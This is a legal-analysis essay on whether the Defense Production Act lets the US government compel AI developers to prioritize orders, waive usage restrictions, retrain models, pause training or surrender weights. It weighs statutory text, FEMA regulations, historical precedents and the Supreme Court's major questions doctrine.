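# Defense Production Act powers over AI developers in a national emergency

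## The Defense Production Act and the parts of an AI company it could reach

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a US law that gives the president power over private industry for national defense. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other business, direct how companies distribute or use goods and services, pay for new production, and demand information. Presidents have used these powers to obtain weapons and, in recent years, ventilators and infant formula. AI developers, the companies that train and sell large artificial intelligence models, also supply things the government wants. In an emergency, the government might want not only priority for its orders but also to have a model altered, halted, or handed over. Whether the Act supports such demands depends on wording that Congress wrote for a war economy and has amended piecemeal since.

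### Origin and structure

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. The Truman administration needed steel, machine tools and factory capacity for the military, and the civilian economy was competing for them. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the Act as a set of tools for managing the nation's productive capacity. The original Act was much broader than the present one. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) had seven titles, which gave the president powers over priorities, allocations and industrial finance, as well as the requisitioning of property (Title II), price and wage controls (Title IV), the settlement of labor disputes (Title V) and limits on consumer and real estate credit (Title VI).

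The powers in those four titles ended in stages. Controls on consumer credit ended in June 1952, the wage, price and labor powers in April 1953, and the requisition power and remaining credit controls at the end of June 1953, when Congress renewed the rest of the Act without them. Congress formally repealed the four titles in 2009, which is why the Act now skips from Title I to Title III to Title VII. The Act also expressly bars the president from reading any part of it as allowing wage or price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution. The three surviving titles have needed regular renewal. Levin counted at least 53 reauthorizations by mid-2025, and most of the powers now run only to 11 December 2026, under a stopgap funding law whose text the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in August.

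Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the government give orders. Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, and can install equipment in privately owned plants, so that American industry makes more of something the country is short of. A firm can turn that money down. The sums have grown, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020.

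Title VII contains the Act's definitions and general provisions. When the president needs information to administer the Act or study the industrial base, he can demand reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony from any person, using subpoenas if necessary. Title VII also gives competitors a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under voluntary agreements approved by the government, and it protects a company from damages for obeying an order that a court later strikes down. The government's review of foreign investment is also in Title VII, but it is a separate system with its own committee and has no bearing on what follows.

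### Priority and allocation

The commands in Title I come from section 101(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)), which contains two powers. Much of the disagreement over AI comes from treating them as one power.

The priority power lets the president require that a contract he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" go ahead of a firm's other contracts. He may also make the firm accept the contract if he finds it capable of performing it. Such an order is called a priority order, or a rated order, after the rating the government attaches to it. If the firm would rather have refused the business, it is a compelled contract. The firm still gets paid, but Title VII forbids it to charge more for a rated order, or to impose different terms, than it would for a generally comparable one. Levin gives the example of a $489.4 million contract from April 2020, for which the Department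 of Health and Human Services used Title I to have General Motors build 30,000 ventilators. Ratings can also attach to contracts between private parties, such as a prime contractor and its supplier. A defense contractor that rents computing time or buys access to a model could therefore pass a rating down to a company that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

The allocation power lets the president direct who gets materials, services and facilities, and for which use. The statute lets him choose whatever method, terms and scale he judges would serve national defense, and he does not need a contract. An allocation order might reserve part of a factory's capacity or cap the quantity of a material that goes to a given use. It can also be what the Commerce Department's regulations call a directive, which requires a firm to take a specified action or refrain from one. On its face, the allocation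 power is much less constrained than the priority power.

The two halves of the sentence also differ in what they attach to. The allocation half lists its objects: materials, services and facilities. The priority half lists none, and speaks only of performance under "contracts or orders". So a president who relied on the priority half alone would not strictly have to show that an AI model is a "material" or a "service"; he would have to show that there is a contract, and that the developer can perform it. (The point matters less in practice, because the standing delegation to cabinet secretaries, described below, brings the three nouns back in.)

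Under section 101(b), the president may not use either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. The statutory text ties this finding to market-wide control, so a single rated order to a single company would not ordinarily require it. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 overview reads the requirement too broadly when it describes the finding as a precondition for using Title I at all.

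Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the fine is trivial. Title VII also lets the government ask a federal court for an injunction, which is probably more useful because defying a court carries its own penalties.

### The definitions

Every demand on an AI company under the Act has to fall within a handful of terms defined in its *Definitions* section, 50 U.S.C. 4552. The section also lists when Congress changed each term.

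The definition of "national defense" determines the purposes for which the government may act. The term means programs to produce or build things for the military or the energy sector, aid to other countries' armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity". It also covers federal emergency preparedness work and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress added stockpiling and foreign military aid in 1953, space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Critical infrastructure has a broad definition that includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health.

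The purpose requirement will seldom be hard to meet in cases involving AI. A military program that uses a model clearly qualifies. An effort to defend the power grid against AI-assisted hacking, or to stop terrorists from getting a model's help with an attack, would most likely qualify too. An emergency in which a developer loses control of its own model is not on the list, so a government lawyer would have to argue that it falls under critical infrastructure or emergency preparedness. General economic rivalry with another country is not on the list either.

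"Materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply. It also includes "any technical information or services ancillary to the use of any such materials". A machine's operating manual, for example, is technical information ancillary to the machine's use. Because the clause is limited to *ancillary* information, it is much less clear whether it covers information that is itself the thing of value.

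"Services" is broader and includes any effort "needed for or incidental to" the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", the construction of facilities, civil transportation, and "other national defense programs and activities". Congress first defined the term separately in 1992, and added the transportation clause and the final catch-all in 2009.

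A demand to develop or modify a model would probably rely on the phrase "critical technology item". A critical technology includes any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense. Before 2009, the definition also covered technologies in certain government plans, but the present version leaves the choice to the president. A critical technology *item* is any material that employs, derives from or utilizes such a technology. If a president designated advanced AI, the servers that run AI models would become critical technology items, because they are materials that utilize the designated technology. Developing software for those servers could then count as an effort incidental to their use, and so as a "service". No court has had to decide whether this reasoning holds, but each step has support in the statute's text.

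"Facilities" covers buildings, structures and other improvements to land, apart from farms, places of worship and private homes. It also covers services relating to the use of a building. "Person" includes individuals, corporations, partnerships and other organized groups, their legal successors, and state and local governments. A developer's corporate form therefore does not exempt it from the Act, even if it is a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation.

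The Act defines materials, services, facilities and person by what they "include", which courts ordinarily take as a sign that the list is open. It defines national defense by what it "means", which ordinarily signals a closed list, but this list ends with "any directly related activity", which leaves room for activities it doesn't name.

### Who would sign the order

The Act gives its powers to the president, but presidents rarely use them personally. The White House's *National Defense Resources Preparedness* (2012), which President Obama signed as Executive Order 13603, divides the work among cabinet secretaries. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), an explainer from a law firm that advises defense contractors, calls the order the government's operating manual for the Act and stresses that it is a standing arrangement that agencies can use without an emergency.

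For Title I, the order assigns each kind of resource to a department: food to Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transportation to Transportation, and water to Defense. Commerce gets "all other materials, services, and facilities", which include chips, data centers and AI models. The secretary of commerce therefore has primary power over AI developers and exercises it through the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls on advanced chips. The bureau administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the regulations that govern rated orders.

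Before Commerce can act, another secretary must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The secretary of defense does this for military programs, the secretary of energy for energy programs, and the secretary of homeland security for everything else. The executive order also tells Commerce to authorize other agencies, as appropriate, to place ratings on their own contracts. If the Pentagon wanted priority access to a model for a military program, the defense secretary would make the determination and a Pentagon contracting officer could issue the rated order under authority delegated by Commerce. An allocation order would more naturally come from Commerce itself, since the clause on sharing authority covers only ratings, though a separate clause lets secretaries redelegate their powers. In a civilian emergency, such as an AI-driven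 attack on hospitals' computer systems, Homeland Security would make the determination and Commerce would most likely issue the order.

If Commerce wanted to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, it would have to send its finding to the president for approval. The executive order applies this procedure to "applicable services" as well as materials, although section 101(b) of the Act mentions only materials. The president must also personally make the determination required before most Title III purchases and subsidies. The power to demand information is easier to use because each agency with delegated authority may issue subpoenas to support it, once an appropriate officer has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Commerce's standing assignment to study the industrial base gives it the most obvious reason to send an AI company a questionnaire.

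President Trump amended the delegation of the Act's powers twice in 2026, both times to address energy. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed on 13 March, let the energy secretary use the Act's special power to maximize domestic energy supplies, which had mostly belonged to Commerce. It also clarified that an agency head who already holds a delegated power need not ask the president before using it, which had been in doubt since Trump declared an energy emergency in 2025. A second White House order of the same title (2026), signed on 8 September, gave the interior secretary a similar share of the energy powers. It also sent disputes between secretaries over energy to the National Energy Dominance Council, joined by the National Security Council when military operations are at stake.

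Neither order changed Commerce's residual authority, so the government would still reach an AI developer through that department, under Obama's 2012 order. The newer orders could affect AI developers indirectly, because data centers use enormous amounts of electricity and the secretaries of energy and the interior are now the officials who could give a data center priority for power, or give another user priority over it. A president could also depart from these standing delegations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump issued separate orders that gave the secretaries of health and of homeland security powers under the Act for that crisis alone. A president facing an AI emergency could do the same, or sign an order to a developer himself.

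### Matching the Act to an AI company

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers called weights, which start out roughly random. During training, the developer runs vast quantities of text, images and other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline certain requests. These refusals are encoded in the weights, unlike usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid customers from using the model in certain ways. A company can waive a contract term by signing a document, but removing a trained refusal usually requires more training.

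Developers need compute, the field's shorthand for specialized chips and the data centers that house them, both to train a model and to run it for customers. Most customers never have access to the weights. They send requests over the internet and receive answers from a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help and retrain it to behave differently. Most leading American developers therefore guard their weights closely, while some companies, many of them Chinese, publish theirs for anyone to download.

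The Act's definitions easily cover an AI developer's computing resources. Chips count as materials because they are articles, components and products, and data centers count as facilities because they are buildings. Cloud time, meaning the rented use of someone else's chips, is a service relating to the use of a building, which the definition of facilities expressly covers. It is arguably also an effort needed for the use of an industrial resource. Developers often rent their compute from a cloud provider, so an order to free up capacity might have to go to the provider instead of the developer.

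Access to a model fits nearly as well. Developers sell it by subscription or by volume, and running a model for a military program is naturally a service under the clause on national defense programs. A developer could object that "effort" implies human work and that a model's answers are automatic, but this objection is weak because people keep the service running and the word "incidental" is broad.

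The Act's definitions are harder to apply to model weights. The government's best argument is that a model is a product, that "products" are materials, and that a list introduced by "includes" should not exclude something merely because it is digital. If that fails, it can call the weights technical information. The developer can respond that the words around "products" (raw materials, commodities, articles, components) suggest goods that a supplier ships, and that a developer that sells only access has never offered the weights to anyone as an item of supply. It can add that when Congress addressed information, it covered only information ancillary to the use of something else, whereas the weights are the product itself. The developer has the stronger argument on the technical-information clause. Whether weights are "products" is an open question, and a company that already licenses copies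 of its weights to cloud providers or to the government would find it harder to deny that they are.

The priority power in section 101(a) excludes "contracts of employment", so the government cannot use a rated order to make a particular researcher take a job or stay in one. It can demand the company's performance, and the company would then have to assign its own people to the work. The allocation power in the same section covers "services" and has no matching exclusion, but it would be a stretch to argue from this that the president may allocate individual engineers. The practical limit may be simpler. A few hundred specialists know how to train a frontier model, and an order to their employer does not stop them from resigning.

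The Act's definitions identify what the government may prioritize or allocate, but they do not specify what "allocate" or "performance" can require a company to do with an asset that fits them. Even if a data center clearly fits a definition, for example, the definition does not establish whether the government could require the company to serve the Pentagon first or to shut the data center down.

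In an emergency, the government might make five kinds of demand on an AI developer. It could require reports on, for example, training runs, safety tests or security, using the information power in Title VII. It could require the developer to serve government users or supply the government with computing time before anyone else, which is the purpose of the first half of section 101(a). It could require the developer to change the product, either by dropping usage restrictions or by retraining the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks. The text doesn't expressly provide for this, so the government would have to treat the change as part of performing a contract or allocating a service. It could order the developer to pause training or withdraw a model, but that would need an allocation power broad enough to keep a facility idle, under a statute whose stated aim is production. Finally,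 it could demand the model's weights, which would closely resemble using the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953.

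## The argument that the Act gives the president broad power over AI firms

Lawyers who read the Act broadly think section 101(a) already supports most of these demands, including some that would change what a developer sells. They first point out that the section requires a president to prove little, since the tests are whether he "deems" an order necessary or appropriate and whether he "finds" the company capable of the work.

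### The wording of section 101(a)

The Act lets the president compel contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate" for national defense, which makes his own judgment the condition. If it covered only contracts that *are* necessary, a firm could ask a judge to decide whether a particular one was. Instead, the firm would have to argue that the president never made that judgment or had no rational basis for it, which is much harder to show. "Or appropriate" broadens the power further, because an order can be appropriate without being necessary. Courts might still examine an unusual order more closely, but the wording gives them a reason to defer to the president.

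Even the main limit on Title I, the scarcity finding in section 101(b), depends on the president's judgment. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* reprints the executive order of 18 March 2020 in which President Trump made that finding for COVID-19. One sentence covered all the health and medical resources needed to respond to the disease, and the order let the health secretary identify more items later. A president could make a similarly broad finding about advanced chips.

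The Act requires that a firm be capable of the work, and doesn't mention whether it has done such work before. A developer that trained its model to refuse certain requests can presumably train it to stop refusing them. The usual objection is that section 101(a) refers to "performance under contracts", which seems to assume an existing contract. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, finds in his policy brief *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) that the section can be read either way. The same sentence lets the president "require acceptance" of contracts, and a firm cannot accept a contract it has already signed. Baker allows that this might mean only new orders under existing contracts, and he also thinks Congress should state more clearly any duty to supply unfamiliar products.

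The Act's history supports the broad reading on new contracts. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's history of the Act for the Army War College, traces the power to the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let President Roosevelt allocate materials and facilities and force businesses to accept contracts. Under that law, the War Production Board oversaw the conversion of whole industries to war work and prohibited nonessential production. When Congress gave President Truman similar powers in 1950, it knew how officials had used them less than a decade earlier. But the 1950 Act also included a separate title on requisition, so the history gives weaker support for using Title I to take property.

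The allocation power gives the broad reading its strongest support. The president may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate. Baker calls this language "broad, if not breathtaking" and suspects it is the sort of thing executive branch lawyers slip into bills unnoticed. A president might use this power to reserve part of a developer's service for the military, on condition that the developer waive its usage restrictions. In a different emergency, he might allow only approved laboratories to use a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

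Congress added "services" to the priority power in 1991, which helps the government apply it to AI. The power had previously covered only "materials and facilities", and a developer could have argued that customers who send requests to a model receive neither. Congress also excluded employment contracts from the power and required extra findings before the president uses a separate energy power in section 101(c), but it wrote no exception for products a firm has never sold or for sales a firm refuses on principle. The government could argue that Congress therefore intended no such exceptions. That argument has limited force, since legislators thinking about steel had little reason to consider a product whose maker wants to control how buyers use it.

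The phrase about conditions also has a weakness. "Manner", "conditions" and "extent" describe how the president may allocate something, but they do not settle whether ordering a company to redesign a service counts as allocating it. The phrase therefore gives the government more support for demanding an existing model on different terms than for demanding a different model.

### What FEMA and Homeland Security have published

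The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises the rest of the government on using the Act. According to Baker, statements on the FEMA and Homeland Security websites "seem to take the view" that companies must accept new contracts, even for products they do not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, an analysis by a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, states without Baker's qualification that the agencies "have taken the broad view". Baker does not quote the statements, and the agencies' publications support only part of his description.

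FEMA's publications clearly support the duty to accept new contracts. Its March 2020 fact sheet, *Use of Defense Production Act Authorities to Support the Pandemic Response*, describes Title I as authority to require that firms accept contracts and orders. Its general web page on the Act, *Defense Production Act*, describes a power to "direct businesses to prioritize and accept contracts". Its advice to officials outside the federal government, *State, Local, Tribal & Territorial Governments Seeking a Priority-Rating Authorization*, says that contractors "must accept all compliant rated orders".

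On unfamiliar products, the guidance mostly weighs against the broad reading. A quick reference guide from FEMA tells businesses to accept a rated order if the material or service is "normally sold by that business" and they can meet the delivery terms. FEMA's *Contractors Supporting a DHS-Issued, Priority-Rated Contract* is confusing. It gives contractors 15 working days to decide on an order and adds, "This applies even if the materials or services are ones you normally provide." The sentence would make more sense, and would support the broad reading, if it said "ones you do not normally provide."

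The best official support for the broad view is a clause in FEMA's regulations. The *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a firm reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless FEMA directs otherwise. FEMA would have little reason to reserve that power if it thought the Act never allowed it to compel such orders. The rules also define "item" to include technical information, processes and services, whereas the Act's definition of materials covers technical information only if it is ancillary to something else. Rozenshtein points to a matching clause in the Commerce Department's regulations, which would ordinarily govern an AI company. But an agency cannot use regulations to give itself powers that Congress withheld, so the clause is better evidence of what officials believe than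 of what the Act permits.

FEMA also took a broad view of its allocation power. FEMA's *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System (EMPAS)*, the May 2020 notice that introduced these rules, explains that the agency chose the provisions that gave it the most flexibility and speed. Other departments' rules reserve allocation for cases where priority orders would fall short or would badly disrupt the economy, and require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. FEMA exempted itself from these policies when a disaster has happened or is imminent. In those cases, it claims the power to allocate the entire supply of a material or restrict how people may use it. Its directives can make a firm stop producing something or divert a service to another purpose.

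FEMA wrote the rules during the pandemic but deliberately did not limit them to health. They apply to any resource over which the president gives the agency Title I authority, and FEMA wanted them ready for immediate use in a future emergency. If an AI-driven attack hit the power grid, the president could therefore give FEMA authority over AI services and have working rules that day. FEMA could give a developer as little as six hours to accept or reject an order. It could also use a rated order to make the developer sell to someone else, such as an electric utility, which would then have to pay. But the rules define allocation as control of the *distribution* of materials, services or facilities, which again fits changing who receives a model better than changing the model itself.

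### Korea, California and the pandemic

The broad reading also draws on how presidents have used the Act. In the Korean War, the government used allocation orders on a scale it has never repeated. Truman held back at first, but Bell recounts that after China entered the war in late November 1950, Truman created the Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. Wilson directed 19 agencies with control over almost every part of the economy. From July 1951, under the Controlled Materials Plan, officials divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian programs each quarter. Manufacturers used their allotments to order metal from the mills. A household appliance maker could have customers and a working factory but not enough steel.

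The plan is good precedent for rationing compute, which is also a scarce input that military and civilian users both want. It is weaker precedent for controlling a model's behavior, because it mainly governed how much metal went where. Congress also narrowed these powers when it renewed Title I in 1953, generally ending their use over the civilian market except where section 101(b) allows it.

Later uses were narrower. During the oil shortages of the 1970s, Bell writes, the government used the priority power to compel oil companies to supply the US military ahead of civilian customers. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, the Clinton administration ordered natural gas suppliers to keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility close to insolvency. The suppliers had been preparing to cut it off because they feared it would not pay. The incoming Bush administration extended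 the orders into February, and gas deliveries continued.

The California orders worked like priority orders, since they made companies sell to a particular buyer. They closely resemble a dispute over an AI company's usage restrictions because the suppliers were willing to sell gas but objected to the terms. But Baker attributes the orders to section 101(c), which applies only to energy and requires the president to find that the supplies are scarce, critical and essential. A government lawyer could cite the orders to show that the Act can override a seller's reluctance, but could not use section 101(c) against an AI developer unless the order helped maximize domestic energy supplies.

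*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (Cecire 2025) calls the use of the Act during the pandemic the widest since the Korean War. The best-known case is the April 2020 priority order for ventilators from General Motors, because a carmaker does not ordinarily make them. FEMA's *Applying the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes a White House instruction to require several companies to "accept, perform and prioritize" federal contracts for medical equipment. GM's contract called for 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and all 30,000 by the end of August. The order's priority rating also helped GM get parts ahead of its suppliers' other customers.

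The GM order is the strongest precedent for making a firm supply something new, but GM had already begun working with Ventec, an established ventilator maker, before Trump ordered it to take the contract. Ventec supplied the design, and GM supplied factory space, workers and purchasing power. No court decided whether the government could have forced GM into an unfamiliar business over its objection. The other ventilator orders that month went to firms already in the medical equipment business, such as Philips and Medtronic, and FEMA's rated order for ten million N95 masks went to 3M, which already made them.

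The government also used the allocation power in 2020, although several accounts overlook it. Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the power since the Korean War, apart from earmarking civilian aircraft for emergencies. FEMA's online overview describes it as unused since the end of the Cold War. But FEMA's own notice of May 2020 confirms that the agency issued an allocation order that April to keep scarce respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves in the country. Customs officers detained export shipments while FEMA decided whether to return the goods for domestic use, buy them or allow their export. The order overrode the sellers' choice of customer but did not require any change to the goods themselves.

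The government used priority ratings for much of its other redirection of medical supplies. Baker counts 18 occasions in the second half of 2020 when the Trump administration used ratings to channel raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration later rated supply contracts so that Merck could help produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker calls this "soft" allocation, because prioritizing enough orders determines who gets a scarce input without a formal allocation order. Rozenshtein and Cecire describe the redirection of supplies as a use of the allocation power, which makes that power look better established than it is. Trump's April 2020 order on meatpacking plants, another allocation measure, raises the separate question of whether the president can use the Act to control how a facility operates.

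### From factories to models

None of these episodes involved a software company's design choices. The Pentagon's roughly 300,000 rated orders a year include software and IT services, so the Act applies to the industry, but those orders are routine purchases of things the sellers already offer. To compel a change in a model, the government would have to combine the wording of section 101(a) with precedents that each match only part of the situation. The government ordered GM to make an unfamiliar product, but GM was willing to do so. The California suppliers had to deal with a buyer they wanted to drop, but the product was ordinary gas.

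That combination became a practical question in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to allow its Claude models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein considered a Pentagon demand for the same model without those contractual restrictions. He found serious arguments on both sides but thought the breadth of the allocation language "arguably tilts in the government's direction". He was more doubtful about forced retraining, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could still argue that retraining is a "service" under the Act's definition.

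The broad reading of the Act is most persuasive when the government wants something a developer already has, even if the developer has never offered it on the terms the government wants. If the government wants a new or altered model, the broad reading depends on the claim that the president can require the work simply because the developer is able to do it. The Act's phrase "any person he finds to be capable" supports that claim, but no president has yet used it to make an unwilling company redesign its product.

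## The argument that the Act reaches only what firms already supply

Lawyers who read the Act narrowly accept that the government can require a firm to fill government orders first. They can also accept that it may make a firm take an order it would rather refuse. But they deny that the president can use Title I to get something the firm does not already supply. On this view, an AI developer might have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but would not have to build the Pentagon a different model.

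### What section 101(a) leaves out

Baker finds the text ambiguous on new contracts, but he writes that if Congress wants companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein responds that the law does not clearly state this, and he counts the omission against the government. This goes further than Baker, who was advising Congress on how to improve the Act and did not predict that a court would reject an order for a new product.

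The Act's wording gives the narrow reading some support that Baker doesn't mention. Section 101(a) lets the president require firms to accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning the priority of defense orders over others. Without this power, a firm could avoid a priority order by refusing the contract. If the power exists only to prevent such refusals, it has little to do with products nobody makes, because there are no other orders for the government's to take priority over. The word "capable" would then identify which suppliers must accept an order, and would not let the president demand anything a firm has the skill to do.

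The government can answer that priority applies to a firm's work as well as its finished goods. Section 101(a) puts defense contracts ahead of "any other contract or order", whatever the other contracts are for. A developer whose engineers are working on commercial models could assign them to a defense model first.

The Act's structure also favors the narrow reading. Title III is partly meant to get companies to make things they do not yet make, and it does this by paying them. Baker notes that before using it, a president must determine that industry "cannot or will not provide needed capacity in a reasonable time" without assistance. Congress therefore expected that companies would sometimes be unwilling, and in Title III it responded by offering them money. But nothing in Title I bars its use when Title III would also work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight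 of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo, describes agencies using both titles for N95 masks in the pandemic: rated orders for the masks themselves, and a $133 million Title III award to expand production.

Liability is a further difficulty. Title VII protects a firm from damages for obeying an order, but Baker thinks the protection does not extend to tort claims, such as a suit by someone injured by a defective product. A firm making a product for the first time would face an unusually high risk of such claims. Baker reports signs that some companies held off making respirators in 2020 until Congress confirmed that a separate law protected them. If Congress had meant Title I to push firms into unfamiliar products, it might have dealt with this risk in the Act. The government could respond that Title VII already does so, since it covers damages for "any act or failure to act" that results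 from compliance.

### Purpose and disuse

The narrow reading also relies on the Act's purpose. Baker quotes its aim of helping to "maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base", and presidents have mostly used it to increase supply. Even in the pandemic, according to the Institute for Law & AI, agencies used the priority power to stimulate production rather than to prevent or regulate it. An order to remove a model's refusals would not obviously increase the supply of anything, since the developer could already be selling the government all the access the government wants.

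This argument is weaker against new products than it appears. A law for increasing supply would be odd if it let the government buy from existing ventilator makers but not have an idle car factory make ventilators. The argument has more force against orders to halt or restrict production, but the institute's memo calls the objection that the Act concerns production and not restriction "legally dubious". The memo was discussing President Biden's demand for safety reports under Title VII, however. The government can also point to the scarcity finding in section 101(b), since Congress evidently knew how to require a shortage and did not require one for every order.

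Some opponents would go further and argue that the allocation power has lapsed because the government has hardly used it since the Korean War. This argument, known as desuetude, is one of at least six challenges Baker expects an AI company to raise. It is probably the weakest of them, because American courts seldom treat a law as repealed because it has gone unused, Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act, and FEMA used the allocation power as recently as April 2020.

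The Energy Department has since made another prominent use of Title I, issuing an order backed by a Justice Department opinion (Roosevelt Institute, 2026). Sable, an oil company, then asked a federal court to confirm that the order freed it from complying with state law. The episode helps the government show that Title I is a working power, but it is a poor precedent for coercion because Sable wanted the order enforced.

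Disuse is more persuasive as evidence of what the Act means. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no president has used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. If the Act had always allowed such orders, one might expect a president to have tried one in 75 years. The government's best answer is that earlier presidents seldom needed such orders, because most manufacturers do not care how the military uses their products.

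### The major questions doctrine

The argument from disuse is also part of the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court has developed for executive claims to great power. A court first asks whether the claimed power has vast economic and political significance. It considers how much money and how many people are involved, whether officials have used the statute this way before, and whether the subject is within their usual work. If the power is major, the government must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute.

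The Court named the doctrine in 2022, when it ruled that the power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a national shift away from coal. In 2023 it ruled that the power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of debt. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress would grant so much power in such general terms, even though both statutes could be read broadly enough to cover the programs.

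*Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025) applies the major questions doctrine to the Defense Production Act. Ward, who heads an industrial base division at the Pentagon, worries that the Act's broad language is the kind the Supreme Court has recently found unclear. There is almost no case law on the Act to reassure officials. Ward infers from the Court's decisions that a program costing $50 billion might count as major, but concedes that dollar thresholds oversimplify the test. *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2023) had already listed the Act among the laws that delegate expansive powers. Ward quotes its warning that the Court was "inviting dozens of Youngstowns", a reference to the 1952 case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills.

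In Ward's main example, a president orders arms makers to build advanced weapons ahead of older models and some foreign orders, and the contractors sue, which delays mobilization. But the Act expressly authorizes the president to put one contract ahead of another, so the doctrine should be least useful to those contractors. It would be more useful to a company ordered to create something new, because the government would have to infer that power from general words.

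### The tariff ruling

The doctrine's most recent major test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth threatened Anthropic. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump had relied on those words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. At one point, the combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

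The Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority joined the textual part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion. He reasoned that tariffs are taxes and that the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The law lists nine things the president may do to imports but does not mention duties. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, by contrast, it names duties and usually limits them.

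Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's discussion of the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, declined to use the doctrine because she thought ordinary interpretation gave the same result. Justice Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that the tariffs would satisfy the doctrine and that it should not apply to foreign affairs.

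The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine disagree about what it requires. Gorsuch thinks it requires Congress to speak clearly before giving away an extraordinary power. Barrett regards it as part of reading a law in context, and would accept less obvious signs of what Congress meant. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls her support "nominal at best" and concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed.

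### How far the ruling carries over

A developer could take several arguments from the tariff case. Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, repeating a warning from the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The majority's reasoning about the text may be more useful, since it had six votes. Title I lets the president prioritize contracts, require firms to accept and perform them, and allocate materials, services and facilities. It does not mention redesigning a product, just as the emergency law did not mention tariffs. No earlier president had found a tariff power in that law, which the same six justices treated as "strong evidence that it does not exist". A developer could make the same argument about forced redesign without relying on the major questions doctrine.

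The government would first distinguish the tariff case by noting that the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion. The Act grants the power to "require acceptance and performance" of a contract, whereas the government had to find a power to tax there in a word that does not normally include one. The Constitution also gives the power to tax to Congress, which made the justices especially reluctant to find that Congress had given it away, and a paid order to a supplier does not raise that concern.

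Part of the majority opinion even helps the government. In 1976 the Court had allowed import fees under a different law, which authorized the president to take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. Roberts distinguished that case partly because the emergency law contains no "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" of that kind. Section 101(a) does have such language, covering whatever the president "deems necessary or appropriate". But the 1962 import law also mentioned duties in nearby text, so the comparison does not prove that "deems" can supply a power missing from the rest of the text. The word may only give the president discretion over when to use the powers he has.

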